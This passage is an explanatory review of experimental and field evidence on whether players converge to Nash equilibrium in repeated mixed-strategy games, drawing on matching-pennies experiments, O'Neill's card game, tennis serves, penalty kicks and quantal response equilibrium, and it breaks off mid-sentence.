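# Do people converge to Nash equilibrium in repeated games? The laboratory evidence

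## What convergence to equilibrium means and how a laboratory tests it

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each person's result depends on other people's choices as well as their own. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. The mathematician John Nash defined it in a one-page article in 1950, and economists and other behavioural scientists have since applied it widely (Holt and Roth, *The Nash equilibrium*, 2004).

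Two researchers at RAND, a California research institute, drew up the payoffs for a small game on the day they heard of Nash's theorem. In the experiment that soon followed, subjects played it more than a hundred times with the same partner. The game became known as the prisoner's dilemma. Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), who tell the story in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*, write that the experiment was meant to show that mutual defection, the equilibrium, is an unlikely outcome of repeated play. Nash later replied in a letter that the theory for a single play might not apply to repetition. Whether the experiment counts against Nash equilibrium therefore depends on whether the subjects were playing a series of separate games or one long game.

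### Payoffs, strategies and best responses

A game has players, a list of actions for each player, and a rule that gives every player a payoff for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that represents how much the player values the result. In a laboratory, it is usually money or points that convert into money. When people play the same game many times, the game they play in each round is called the stage game.

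A pure strategy is a single action chosen with certainty. A mixed strategy is a random choice among actions with set probabilities, such as a coin toss. An action's expected payoff is the average of its possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. A best response is the action with the highest expected payoff, given a belief about what the opponent will do.

Friedman (2022), in *Stochastic Equilibria*, splits Nash equilibrium into two assumptions, that players hold accurate beliefs about what others will do and that they best respond to those beliefs. Either can fail without the other. Accurate beliefs are the more demanding assumption, because rational players can still have wrong expectations. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that even when all players know that all are rational, they need not expect the same equilibrium. They also observe that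 play after several rounds is often much closer to equilibrium than play in the first, which suggests that people get there, when they do, by learning. Holt (2026), in *Stochastic game theory*, similarly uses models of introspection for games played once, models of learning for how play adjusts, and equilibrium for the stable behaviour afterwards. On that view, a failure to reach equilibrium is stronger evidence against the theory in the fiftieth round than in the first.

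### A worked example

Two players, Row and Column, each choose Heads or Tails at the same time. Row earns X if both choose Heads, 1 if both choose Tails, and nothing otherwise. Column earns 1 if the choices differ and nothing if they match. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column: Heads | Column: Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Heads** | X, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Row: Tails** | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

No pair of pure strategies is an equilibrium, because Column would rather have switched after a match and Row would rather have switched after a mismatch. So both players must mix in equilibrium. A player will mix only if both actions have the same expected payoff, since otherwise the player would always choose the better one.

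Let q be the probability that Column plays Heads. Row's expected payoff is qX from Heads and 1 − q from Tails. These are equal when qX = 1 − q, which gives q = 1/(1 + X). Let p be the probability that Row plays Heads. Column is paid for Heads only when Row plays Tails, so Column's expected payoff is 1 − p from Heads and p from Tails. These are equal when p = 1/2.

When X = 1, both players choose Heads with probability 0.5. When X = 9, Row still does, but Column chooses Heads with probability 0.1. Row's average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and Column's stays at 0.5.

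Most people find it odd that multiplying Row's prize for Heads by nine doesn't change how often Row should play Heads. It doesn't because Row's mixture has to keep Column indifferent, and Column's payoffs have not changed. If Row played Heads even slightly more often, Column's best response would be Tails every time, and then Row would do better with Tails. Only Column has to adjust, by playing Heads rarely enough to offset Row's larger prize. In Friedman's general solution for games of this type, each player's equilibrium probabilities likewise depend only on differences between the opponent's payoffs.

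The prediction is precise and counterintuitive, so experimenters have used the game often. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2002), in *Risk Averse Behavior in Generalized Matching Pennies Games*, reanalysed a 1995 experiment by Jack Ochs that set X at 1, 4 and 9, for which Column's equilibrium share of Heads is 50, 20 and 10 per cent respectively. Friedman and Ward (2019), in *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games*, multiplied the other payoffs by 20 and used six values of X from 1 to 80. Column's equilibrium share falls from 95 to 20 per cent over that range. Row's equilibrium share is one half in all of these games.

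### Frequencies, behaviour and beliefs

Suppose subjects play the game with X = 1 for many rounds, and Row chooses Heads in half of them. This is convergence in frequencies, which means that the share of rounds in which a player chooses each action approaches the equilibrium share. It is the easiest kind of convergence to measure, but the weakest evidence that subjects are playing the equilibrium. If Row simply alternated between Tails and Heads, the share of Heads would still approach one half, but Row would not be randomising, and a Column player who spotted the pattern would win every round.

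Convergence in behaviour also requires each round's choice to become a random draw with the equilibrium probabilities, independent of past rounds. *Testing the TASP* (Cason, Friedman and Hopkins, 2009) uses the alternating sequence as an illustration and credits the distinction to *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (Foster and Young, 2003). To test for convergence in behaviour, an experimenter needs the order of the choices as well as their totals, and checks whether past rounds help to predict the next choice.

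Players can earn less than they would in equilibrium even when they use each action as often as the equilibrium predicts. Fudenberg and Levine discuss a game in which two people each earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. In one equilibrium, both choose by tossing a coin and earn one half on average. If both instead best respond to the opponent's past frequencies, and both start with the same leaning, they switch back and forth in step. Each still uses each action half the time, but both earn 0 in every round. Fudenberg and Levine do not regard this as a satisfactory kind of convergence.

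Averaging over people also hides how individuals play. If half of a group always plays Heads and the other half always plays Tails, the group's average matches a 50-50 mix, even though no member is randomizing.

Beliefs can converge as well as actions, and either can converge without the other. Suppose X = 9 and one in ten Column players wrongly expects Row to favour Tails, and so always plays Heads, while the other nine wrongly expect Row to favour Heads, and so always play Tails. Column players then choose Heads 10 per cent of the time overall, as in equilibrium, although all their beliefs are wrong. Players can also hold correct beliefs without playing the equilibrium. A Row player who correctly expects Heads 10 per cent of the time has an expected payoff of 0.9 from either action, so the belief gives no reason to mix in the equilibrium proportion, or to mix at all.

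Experimenters measure beliefs by asking subjects to state them and paying for accuracy. Cason and colleagues had subjects state a probability for each of the opponent's four possible actions. A subject who assigned a probability of 1 to a single action earned 10 units of experimental currency if the opponent chose it and nothing otherwise. A subject who spread the probability evenly earned 6.25 whatever the opponent did. Under this payment rule, subjects maximize their expected payment by reporting their beliefs honestly. The payments were small relative to the game's payoffs, so subjects had little reason to misstate a belief as insurance against a bad round.

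### One partner or many

Nash's objection to the RAND experiment was serious because a strategy for a repeated game is a plan for the whole series, and it can make a player's action in one round depend on what the partner did in earlier rounds. This allows equilibria that the stage game does not have.

In the game with X = 9, for example, suppose that a fixed pair settles into a cycle of three rounds: both play Heads once, and then they mismatch twice. Row averages 3 per round and Column 2/3, so both do better than in the stage-game equilibrium, where they average 0.9 and 1/2. In any single round, one of them could gain by deviating. But if each expects a deviation to end the cycle and lead to stage-game equilibrium play in every later round, both do better by keeping to the cycle, provided that they care enough about later rounds and there is no known last round. The cycle is then a Nash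 equilibrium of the repeated game. Many other cycles also beat the stage-game equilibrium for both players, including one with three mismatches instead of two. Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem: with enough patience, players can sustain almost any average payoffs that give each of them more than they could guarantee alone.

Two things limit this. With X = 1 the payoffs in every cell add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss and they have nothing to bargain over. The argument also fails if the players know which round is the last and the stage game has only one equilibrium, because no threat is credible in the final round, hence none in the round before, and so on back to the start. An experimenter cannot assume, however, that subjects reason backwards like this.

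With fixed pairs, subjects who depart from the stage-game equilibrium may not have reached any equilibrium, or they may have reached a different one. Crawford (2001), in *Introduction to Experimental Game Theory*, describes how much the choice of protocol can matter. Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had pairs of subjects choose among seven levels of effort, with payoffs that depended on a player's own effort and the lower effort in the pair. When partners stayed together for seven rounds, 12 of 14 pairs raised that minimum to the most profitable level, many after starting low. When partners changed every round, efforts stayed widely dispersed and showed no trend. Crawford notes that equilibrium of the repeated game does not explain the difference, since it is consistent with any pattern over time, including the opposite one.

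Random rematching is the usual remedy. If subjects meet a new opponent each round and cannot tell who it is, then, as Fudenberg and Levine argue, nobody has much reason to give up money now to influence that person later. The remedy works only approximately in laboratory-sized groups. Ochs had sixteen subjects per game, who kept the same role for 56 to 64 rounds, so with eight people on each side, each subject would have met each opponent seven or eight times. The design is protected because subjects did not know when they were meeting the same opponent again. Hiding players' past actions matters as much as changing partners. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, a study of repeated social dilemmas, explains that a player who faces a stream of strangers, each able to see how that player treated the last one, is in the same position as a player who faces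 one partner with a memory of one round.

Rematching reduces the number of independent observations, because subjects who share opponents influence one another. The cautious approach is to count each session as one observation, so Cason and colleagues' 144 subjects, spread over twelve sessions, yield only twelve observations. When pairs stay fixed, each pair is an independent observation. Fixed pairs suit games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, because extra equilibria are hardly a concern there. Jason Shachat's study of such games, which Crawford also reviews, kept each pair together for 60 rounds.

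### Inside a session

The sessions that Cason and colleagues ran at Purdue University and the University of California, Santa Cruz, are typical in most respects. Twelve people sat at networked computers and played a four-action game similar to rock-paper-scissors for 80 rounds, a number they knew in advance. The computer paired them randomly and anonymously each round. The instructions labelled the actions A to D and avoided the words "game" and "play". They referred to "the person you are paired with" because a word like "opponent" might suggest how to behave. After each round, subjects saw the other person's action, their own payoff and the distribution of choices in the room. Ten rounds were chosen by dice roll at the end for payment in cash, so that accumulated winnings would not make subjects bolder or more careful. A session lasted about two hours, though a tornado warning ended one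 after 70 rounds.

Feedback of this kind makes learning possible. Friedman and Ward wanted to rule out learning, so they withheld all results from subjects until the end and never presented the same game twice within three rounds.

Payment raises a subtler problem, because the theory uses the value players place on results, and nine dollars may be worth less than nine times one dollar to someone who dislikes risk. Ochs paid in lottery tickets for a cash prize, since a person who can only win or lose one prize should, in theory, care only about the chance of winning it. The method seems not to have worked. In their 2002 paper, Goeree and colleagues estimated almost the same aversion to risk from Ochs's data as from two experiments with other matching-pennies games. On their estimate, a payoff of 9 is worth about 3.6 times a payoff of 1, which raises Column's equilibrium share of Heads from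 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. Row's equilibrium share stays at one half because Column's payoffs are only ever 0 or 1, so Row's behaviour gives the cleaner test of the theory.

Experiments also differ in length, from ten rounds in some to 150 in others. Cason and colleagues ask whether play that still shows patterns when a session ends is moving away from equilibrium, will only ever come close, or has not arrived yet. One way to investigate this is to fit a curve that separates the starting tendency from the long-run one and estimates where play is heading. In their game, equilibrium play uses the fourth action half the time. The long-run estimate differed significantly from one half in three of the four treatments. In the remaining treatment, subjects chose the action in 42 per cent of rounds and the long-run estimate did not differ significantly from one half, but this is weak support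 for equilibrium because the margin of error around the estimate runs from roughly 31 to 59 per cent.

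## Games that require unpredictable play: students, professionals and field data

Nash equilibrium is most likely to predict play in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. In these games, repetition adds no equilibria, even when the same pair plays many rounds. The prediction is also easier to defend because players can follow it without any beliefs about the opponent. A player can work out the worst result each strategy could bring and choose the strategy whose worst result is best. Game theorists call this minimax play, and in two-person zero-sum games it coincides with Nash equilibrium play.

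Early experiments nevertheless gave the theory so little support that researchers had almost stopped running them by the mid-1960s, according to the game theorist Barry O'Neill, whom Levitt, List and Reiley quote in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field* (2009).

### O'Neill's card game

O'Neill revived the subject in 1987 with a card game. Two players, Row and Column, each hold a Joker, an Ace, a Deuce and a Trey, and both play one card at the same time. Row wins if both play the Joker, or if they play two different cards from the other three. Otherwise, Column wins.

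| | Column: Joker | Column: Ace | Column: Deuce | Column: Trey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row: Joker** | Row | Column | Column | Column |
| **Row: Ace** | Column | Column | Row | Row |
| **Row: Deuce** | Column | Row | Column | Row |
| **Row: Trey** | Column | Row | Row | Column |

The Ace, Deuce and Trey are interchangeable, so in equilibrium a player uses them equally often. Let j be the probability that Column plays the Joker, so that Column plays each other card with probability (1 − j)/3. Row's Joker wins with probability j, and Row's Ace, which wins against the Deuce and the Trey, wins with probability 2(1 − j)/3. In equilibrium these probabilities must be equal, so j = 0.4. The same calculation from Column's side gives 0.4 for Row's Joker. Both players should play the Joker in 40 per cent of rounds and each other card in 20 per cent, and Row should win 40 per cent of the time.

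Aversion to risk, which complicates matching-pennies experiments with large prizes, makes no difference here because a round has only two outcomes.

Twenty-five pairs of students played 105 rounds each, producing 5,250 decisions. The pooled results came close to the prediction, and O'Neill took them as support for minimax play. But the share of rounds that Row wins is weak evidence. If both players ignored the payoffs and played each card a quarter of the time, Row would win 43.75 per cent of rounds, not far from the predicted 40. If just one of them played the equilibrium mixture, Row would win 40 per cent on average whatever the other did.

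Okano (2008), in *Minimax Play by Teams*, repeated the game at the University of Tokyo and got similar totals. Eighteen pairs of students played on computers, with colours in place of the card names because O'Neill's subjects had favoured the Ace. Over 132 rounds, each of the sixteen combinations came up within one or two percentage points of its predicted frequency. Okano (2014), in *Reexamination of Teams Play in Mixed-Strategy Game Experiment*, lists each player's choices, which fit the prediction much less closely. Row players as a group chose the Joker 40.6 per cent of the time and Column players 42.5 per cent, but individuals ranged from 28 to 53 per cent. Chance alone would rarely take a minimax player outside a range of about 32 to 48 per cent.

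### Patterns in the order of play

O'Neill's subjects came close to the minimax frequencies as a group, but those totals also leave out the order of the choices. Brown and Rosenthal (1990), in *Testing the Minimax Hypothesis*, reanalysed O'Neill's data to test whether a player's next card depended on either player's earlier cards, which it would not under minimax play. They found that players' choices were strongly correlated with their own earlier choices. Several players also responded to their opponents' earlier choices to a statistically significant degree. Play did not move towards minimax as the players gained experience.

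The dependence on opponents' past moves is the more interesting result. Against someone who plays the equilibrium mixture, every card wins equally often, so the opponent's history is useless. Anyone who reacts to that history presumably thinks it contains a pattern. Brown and Rosenthal conclude that the players had rejected minimax as a description of their opponents. The players were right to reject it, since their opponents' choices did contain patterns. But reacting to past moves also makes a player's own choices predictable.

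Another explanation for serial correlation is that people are bad at producing random sequences. Okano, reviewing the psychology literature, notes that the sequences people make up alternate too often, contain too few long runs and keep the totals for each option too even over short stretches. Competition seems to help. Levitt and colleagues cite work by Budescu and Rapoport in which people came closer to randomness when they played against someone than when they were told to be random.

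### Asking players for their mixtures

A player who doesn't play the Joker 40 per cent of the time may be randomising poorly, or may not be aiming for 40 per cent. Shachat (2002), in *Mixed strategy play and the minimax hypothesis*, separated the two possibilities with a version of O'Neill's game in which subjects did not have to randomise in their heads. In each round, a subject filled a box with 100 cards in any combination of four colours, and a random draw from the box determined the action. A minimax player would put in 40 cards of the Joker's colour and 20 of each of the others. A subject who wanted to play one action for certain could use a single colour.

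The subjects' choices again differed from minimax, and so did the mixtures they put in the box, so poor randomising cannot be the whole explanation. *A hidden Markov model for the detection of pure and mixed strategy* (Shachat, Swarthout and Wei, 2014) reports that some subjects in experiments of this kind choose a single action almost every time, some almost always mix, and others alternate between long stretches of each. Those who mix often tend towards an equal split over some of the actions rather than the equilibrium proportions.

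The box may itself affect behaviour, since subjects may mix because the experimenter gave them a device for mixing. They may also fill the box with one colour and randomise in their heads. Shachat and his co-authors therefore tried to infer strategies from ordinary choices. Their statistical model assumes that a player follows one hidden strategy for a while and then may switch to another. The subjects played against a computer that always used its equilibrium mixture. The estimates again showed both pure and mixed play, and mixing in equal proportions was more common than the equilibrium mixture.

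Binmore, Swierzbinski and Proulx (2001) reported support for von Neumann's minimax theory in *Does Minimax Work?*, the most favourable verdict from an experiment of this type. Okano lists the same experiment among those in which players do not consistently follow the equilibrium strategy, especially as individuals. The two readings are compatible, because the theory can roughly describe how subjects play even when the exact equilibrium probabilities fail a statistical test. Much of the disagreement with Shachat also seems to come from different standards of success. Shachat asked a narrower question, whether individuals intend to play the minimax mixture, and an approximate match in aggregate play does not answer it.

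### Tennis players

Subjects in these experiments learn the rules in minutes and play for small sums for an hour or two. In *Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (2001), Walker and Wooders argued that this may be too little time to learn to play unpredictably. They studied professional tennis players, who have years of practice at a game in which opponents can exploit predictable play.

Each point in a tennis match can be treated as a small zero-sum game. The server aims to the receiver's left or right, and the receiver leans one way or the other at the same moment. Nobody knows the payoffs, which are the server's chances of winning the point in each of the four cases, so nobody can calculate the equilibrium mixture. But a server who mixes in equilibrium must win equally often in both directions. The receiver keeps the two win rates equal by leaning more often towards the side where the server is doing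 well, so equal win rates are mainly evidence about the receiver.

The data came from ten matches at major tournaments. The chances of winning a point depend on who is serving and from which side of the court, so each match counted as four separate games, 40 in all. Walker and Wooders tested whether servers won equally often when serving left and right. At the 5 per cent level, they rejected equal win rates in one game, when about two rejections would be expected by chance. In that game, Pete Sampras, serving from one side of the court at the 1995 US Open, won 61 per cent of points after serving left and 85 per cent after serving right. The order of serves fitted the theory less well, because players switched direction too often. Psychologists find the same error when people make up random sequences, although the same tests showed far larger departures from randomness in experimental data.

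Some of these 40 tests had low power, meaning little chance of detecting a real departure from equilibrium. In a match against Stan Smith at Wimbledon in 1974, Ken Rosewall served from one side of the court 70 times to the left and 5 times to the right. He won 50 of the points served to the left (71 per cent) and 3 of those served to the right (60 per cent). With only five serves to the right, no test could distinguish that difference from luck. Low power became the standard objection to sports studies.

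Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, addressed the objection using nearly 500,000 serves from more than 3,000 matches, recorded by the ball-tracking system Hawk-Eye. They also devised a more powerful test. It has a random component, so they ran it many times on the same data and recorded how often it rejected equal win rates at the 5 per cent level. It never rejected them for men's first serves, but did so in 45 per cent of runs for women's first serves. It rejected them in every run on O'Neill's 5,250 decisions, even though the tennis sample was much larger.

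Skill also mattered within tennis. In women's matches, the data clearly rejected equal win rates when the receiver ranked below the median, but came nowhere near rejecting them when the receiver ranked above it. Both men and women served in patterns, but women did so more than men, and lower-ranked men more than higher-ranked men. Gauriot and colleagues suspect that incentives explain the gap between men and women. Men win 64 per cent of points on their own serve and women 58 per cent, so a man who receives badly or serves predictably has more to lose.

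The latest evidence is against equilibrium play. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) included serves aimed at the receiver's body and let the chance of winning depend on the score and on the direction of the two previous first serves. They rejected equal win probabilities across serve directions for most elite players, including Roger Federer, Rafael Nadal and Novak Djokovic. Serve directions can win equally often on average but not after a particular run of serves, and a test that pools all the serves will miss this difference.

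They then calculated each server's best response. They estimated that Nadal's would raise his chance of winning a service game against Djokovic from 71 to 91.5 per cent. Raising a server's share of points from 50 to 55 per cent raises their share of games from 50 to 62.3 per cent, so small gains on each point add up. The calculation assumes that Djokovic would go on receiving as before, but the best response is a fixed plan that a receiver would eventually learn, so a gain of that size is unlikely to last. According to the estimates, most of the error comes from servers' wrong beliefs about where they and their opponents are strong, rather than from a failure to act on those beliefs.

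The same study weakens the evidence from serial correlation that tennis players depart from equilibrium. Equilibrium play can itself contain patterns if repeating a serve changes its chance of success, because the server has just practised the movement or the receiver has just seen it. This explanation does not apply to O'Neill's students, since playing an Ace does not make the next Ace any better.

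### Footballers and poker players in the laboratory

Penalty kicks in football gave the theory clearer support than tennis did. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals play minimax*, studied 1,417 kicks and found that players did equally well in each direction and that their choices were serially independent. Gauriot and colleagues object that a kicker usually faces a different goalkeeper each time, so the kicks don't all belong to the same game.

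In *Experientia docet*, Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2008) had professional footballers play two games in the laboratory, first a two-action game modelled on the penalty kick and then O'Neill's game, which none of them had seen before. The footballers played very close to equilibrium and without serial correlation in both games, while college students did not. In O'Neill's game, the professionals chose the four actions 39.8, 20.0, 19.8 and 20.4 per cent of the time overall, compared with the predicted 40, 20, 20 and 20. Palacios-Huerta and Volij concluded that the footballers had transferred a skill from the pitch to an unfamiliar task.

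Wooders (2010), in *Does Experience Teach?*, reanalysed the data and found that too many of the professional footballers matched the equilibrium frequencies more closely than random play normally would. Over 200 rounds, a player who draws the Joker with probability 0.4 will play it 80 times on average, but will miss 80 by seven or more about a third of the time. When Wooders split the session in half, the fit got worse, and players who had overused a card in the first half tended to underuse it in the second. People who keep a rough tally of their choices and correct imbalances would produce this pattern. Their overall frequencies would be very close to equilibrium, but an opponent who kept the same tally could predict their play.

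Levitt and colleagues looked for the transfer of skill in other professionals. They recruited poker players at the World Series of Poker, 11 of whom had won a major title, and 32 people from three American professional football teams, nearly all of them squad players. Students provided a baseline. Subjects played 75 rounds in each role, and students earned 25 cents per win while professionals earned a dollar.

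In Hide and Seek, one of the games, players choose red or black, and in equilibrium both choose red 67 per cent of the time. Students chose it 61 per cent of the time and poker players 56 per cent. More than half of the individuals in each group departed significantly from the equilibrium mixture. In O'Neill's game the group totals were closer to equilibrium, but between about 20 and 45 per cent of individuals still departed significantly from it, compared with the 5 per cent expected by chance. The American footballers' totals were further from equilibrium than those of the students or the poker players. Play was similar in early and late rounds, so there was no sign of convergence.

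The poker players played much the same way against a computer programmed to exploit any departure from minimax, so it seems unlikely that they departed from it mainly because they expected their opponents to do so. Levitt and colleagues think it more likely that the professionals did not recognise the task. They asked twelve of the footballers whether the game reminded them of any other, and none mentioned penalties. They asked the other twenty about penalties directly, and five gave a clear yes.

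This does not refute the Spanish result. The American players knew the number of rounds in advance, played fewer of them, and faced teammates in a locker room, and not every pair included a goalkeeper. Levitt and colleagues say they do not know which of these differences, if any, mattered. Their experiment does show that people who randomise for a living do not always do so in other games with the right payoffs.

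### Teams of two

Professionals rarely work alone, as tennis players have coaches and football clubs study their opponents. This led Okano to ask whether discussion could produce the same improvement in students. Alongside the 36 individuals, 36 two-person teams played O'Neill's game against other teams. Teammates sat at one computer, talked freely and agreed on each choice. A winning team earned twice as much as a winning individual, so the stake per person was the same.

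Teams came closer to minimax than individuals did. Three of the 36 teams departed significantly from the equilibrium mixture, compared with eight of the 36 individuals. Chance alone would produce about two in each group. Unlike individuals, teams won equally often with each card. Some of the individuals' losses came in streaks, in which a Column player kept playing the Joker while the opponent was also playing it. More individuals than teams played all four cards equally often. A partner may help by noticing that a way of playing isn't working.

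Individuals who overplayed the Joker in the first half of the session generally overplayed it in the second, with a correlation of 0.71 between the halves. Okano found no significant correlation for teams, whether positive or negative, whereas Wooders had found a negative one for footballers. But the teams' choices were still serially correlated, so only the frequencies of their choices had converged to equilibrium. Further experiments, with Hide and Seek and with teams against individuals, did not settle why teams do better.

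### Group totals, individual tests and statistical power

Pooled data can hide individual players' departures from equilibrium. When Okano pooled all the players in the team experiment and compared the frequencies of the sixteen card combinations with the prediction, the individuals fitted slightly better than the teams, even though they fitted worse when examined one by one. One player's excess of Jokers had cancelled another's shortage. Levitt and colleagues remark that minimax does relatively well by the standards of social science, and agreement in the totals can still help with forecasting a crowd, though not much with forecasting a particular opponent.

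Equilibrium has limits even as a forecast of aggregate play. The shares of red in Hide and Seek, 61 and 56 per cent, both lie between the equilibrium share and an even split, and many subjects who state their mixtures are also drawn to an even split. O'Neill's totals may look close to equilibrium partly because his game suits the theory.

A statistically significant departure is firm evidence that a player is not drawing from the equilibrium mixture, but it doesn't measure the size of the departure. Tests can detect trivial biases over many rounds and miss large ones over few. Levitt and colleagues had a computer play Hide and Seek with a 50-50 mix, far from the equilibrium 67-33, and their test detected the departure only 65 per cent of the time. Some players who passed such tests were therefore not playing minimax.

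Players, like statisticians, have trouble detecting an opponent's small departures from equilibrium. Suppose that Row plays the Joker 30 per cent of the time in O'Neill's game instead of 40. A Column player who knew this could play the Joker every time and win 70 per cent of rounds instead of 60, at least until Row reacted. Over 75 rounds at 25 cents each, Column would gain less than two dollars. A standard test would detect Row's bias only about four times in ten, even with data from all 75 rounds. Players who depart from equilibrium by this much therefore lose little, and their opponents are unlikely to exploit the bias enough to make them correct it.

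## Experiments that change the payoffs, and quantal response equilibrium

O'Neill's subjects departed from equilibrium in different directions, so their errors partly cancelled in the totals. Errors stop cancelling when an experimenter raises one player's payoff for one action. People in that role then choose the action more often, although in a mixed equilibrium their own mixture should stay the same. Economists call this the own-payoff effect.

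### The own-payoff effect

Goeree and Holt (2001), in *Ten Little Treasures of Game Theory and Ten Intuitive Contradictions*, found a very large effect in three matching-pennies games that subjects played once. Row earned 80 cents if both chose Tails, and 80, 320 or 44 cents, depending on the game, if both chose Heads. Column earned 80 cents if the choices differed. Every other payoff was 40 cents. Subtracting 40 from each payoff and dividing by 40 gives the game from the worked example, with X equal to 1, 7 and 0.1.

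| Row's prize for two Heads | Row plays Heads: equilibrium | Row plays Heads: observed | Column plays Heads: equilibrium | Column plays Heads: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 50% | 48% | 50% | 48% |
| 320 cents | 50% | 96% | 12.5% | 16% |
| 44 cents | 50% | 8% | 91% | 80% |

Row players almost always chose the side with their larger prize. Even with Column choosing Heads only 16 per cent of the time, Heads earned Row about 85 cents on average, compared with about 74 for Tails. Most Column players seem to have anticipated Row's choice, since they avoided Heads when the prize was large.

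Repetition appears to weaken the effect without removing it. Ochs (1995), in *Games with unique, mixed strategy equilibria*, found that after some fifty rounds subjects still chose the action with their own highest payoff significantly more often than equilibrium predicts. McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber (2000), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, also repeated the game with X = 9. Their Row players chose Heads about 64 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent in equilibrium, and their Column players about 24 per cent, against 10 per cent. Row's 64 per cent is much closer to equilibrium than 96 per cent, though the payoffs and subjects also differed.

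### Logit choice

Nash equilibrium assumes that players always choose the better action, however small its advantage. Psychologists who asked people to judge which of two lights was brighter found that the judgements became erratic when the lights were nearly equal. Logit choice applies the same idea to payoffs. If action j has expected payoff u(j), a player chooses it with probability

P(j) = exp(λu(j)) / [exp(λu(1)) + exp(λu(2)) + … + exp(λu(n))],

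where n is the number of actions and the parameter λ (lambda) sets how sharply choice follows payoff. With two actions, only the difference in their expected payoffs matters. If λ = 1, an action that is better by 1 has a 73 per cent chance of being chosen, and one that is better by 3 has a 95 per cent chance. Expensive mistakes are therefore rarer than cheap ones.

The formula can be derived by assuming that a player perceives each action's expected payoff plus a random disturbance, then picks the action that looks best. If the disturbances are independent draws from the extreme value distribution, which is roughly bell-shaped, the choice probabilities take the logit form. The disturbance could be a slip in calculating the payoff, or something the player cares about that the experimenter left out of the payoff table.

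Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs does not change the choice probabilities in the formula. Multiplying them all by four has the same effect as multiplying λ by four, so an estimate of λ is hard to interpret without knowing the units of payment.

### Quantal response equilibrium

Logit choice describes one person facing known odds. In a game, the odds depend on the opponent, who also makes mistakes. Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey accounted for this in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium (QRE), in which everyone chooses noisily and correctly anticipates the noise in others' choices.

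Let π be a list of choice probabilities for all players, and let u(i, π) be player i's expected payoffs from each action when the others choose according to π. A quantal response function σ(i) turns those payoffs into choice probabilities. Then π is a quantal response equilibrium (QRE) if π(i) = σ(i)(u(i, π)) for every player i. Logit QRE uses the logit formula for σ. Players' beliefs about each other's choice probabilities are correct, as in Nash equilibrium, so QRE relaxes only the assumption that players best respond.

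In the game with X = 9, let p be the probability that Row plays Heads and q the probability that Column does. Heads gives Row an expected advantage over Tails of 9q − (1 − q), or 10q − 1, and gives Column one of (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p. A logit QRE must satisfy both of these equations:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(10q − 1))]

q = 1 / [1 + exp(−λ(1 − 2p))]

These equations can be solved by trial and error, though not by an algebraic formula. Take λ = 1 and suppose that Row plays Heads half the time. Column then has no preference, so it also plays Heads half the time. Row's logit response is to play Heads 98 per cent of the time, to which Column responds by playing Heads 28 per cent of the time, and Row then plays it 85 per cent of the time. Repeating these steps leads to probabilities of about 0.89 for Row and 0.31 for Column, where each is the logit response to the other.

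| λ | Row plays Heads | Column plays Heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.10 |
| Limit as λ goes to infinity | 0.50 | 0.10 |

When λ is zero, payoffs have no influence and both players choose each side half the time. As λ goes to infinity, logit choice becomes best response and the QRE approaches the Nash equilibrium. Between these limits, Row's share of Heads first rises and then falls as λ increases. At low λ, Column responds so weakly to Row's choices that Row can keep favoring Heads for the prize. At high λ, Column avoids Heads almost as often as in the Nash equilibrium, which removes nearly all of Row's reason to prefer it. The model therefore produces the own-payoff effect at every λ above zero, with no special assumption about prizes.

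### Direction and size

In the experiment by McKelvey and colleagues, logit QRE correctly predicts the direction of the departures from Nash equilibrium, but not their size. No value of λ produces both the 64 per cent observed for Row and the 24 per cent observed for Column. At the λ that gives 24 per cent for Column, logit QRE predicts that Row will play Heads nearly 90 per cent of the time.

Replacing the logit formula with another smooth curve would not help. Given how Column played, Row lost 1.4 on average by choosing Tails, yet chose it 36 per cent of the time. Column lost only 0.28 by choosing Heads and chose it 24 per cent of the time. If both roles shared one response curve, Row would have chosen Tails less often than Column chose Heads, because Row's mistake lost more.

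Allowing for risk aversion can fix this. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey estimated from Ochs's data that players value a payoff of 9 only about 3.6 times as much as a payoff of 1. With that estimate, Row loses only about 0.1 by playing Tails, which is less than Column loses by playing Heads, and the predicted error rates are in the right order. But this adds a parameter to the model. It also changes what the experiment is evidence for, because part of the departure from Nash equilibrium then comes from how players value money.

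McKelvey and colleagues tested the prediction that stakes matter. Quadrupling every payoff does not change the Nash equilibrium, but in QRE it has the same effect as quadrupling λ. Going from λ = 1 to λ = 4 should cut Column's share of Heads from 31 to 13 per cent. In the laboratory, Column's share hardly changed, going from about 24 to 26 per cent, while Row's fell from about 64 to 59. They found little support for the predictions about payoff size. A version of QRE that let players differ in how noisily they choose fitted the data significantly better.

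### Rival explanations in twelve games

A single game with one unusual payoff cannot show whether QRE is the right explanation, because other theories of human error also predict an own-payoff effect. Selten and Chmura (2008), in *Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games*, compared five theories across twelve games. They divided 864 students at the University of Bonn into 108 independent groups of eight. Each student played one game for 200 rounds, always in the same role, against randomly changing opponents from their group.

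In a pilot with a game like Ochs's, subjects had often reported trying to cooperate, so failed cooperation might explain some of the own-payoff effect. Selten and Chmura therefore made six of the games constant-sum, so that players could not both gain by cooperating. The other six had the same best responses but left some room for cooperation.

Besides Nash equilibrium and QRE, they tested three theories of where choice frequencies settle:

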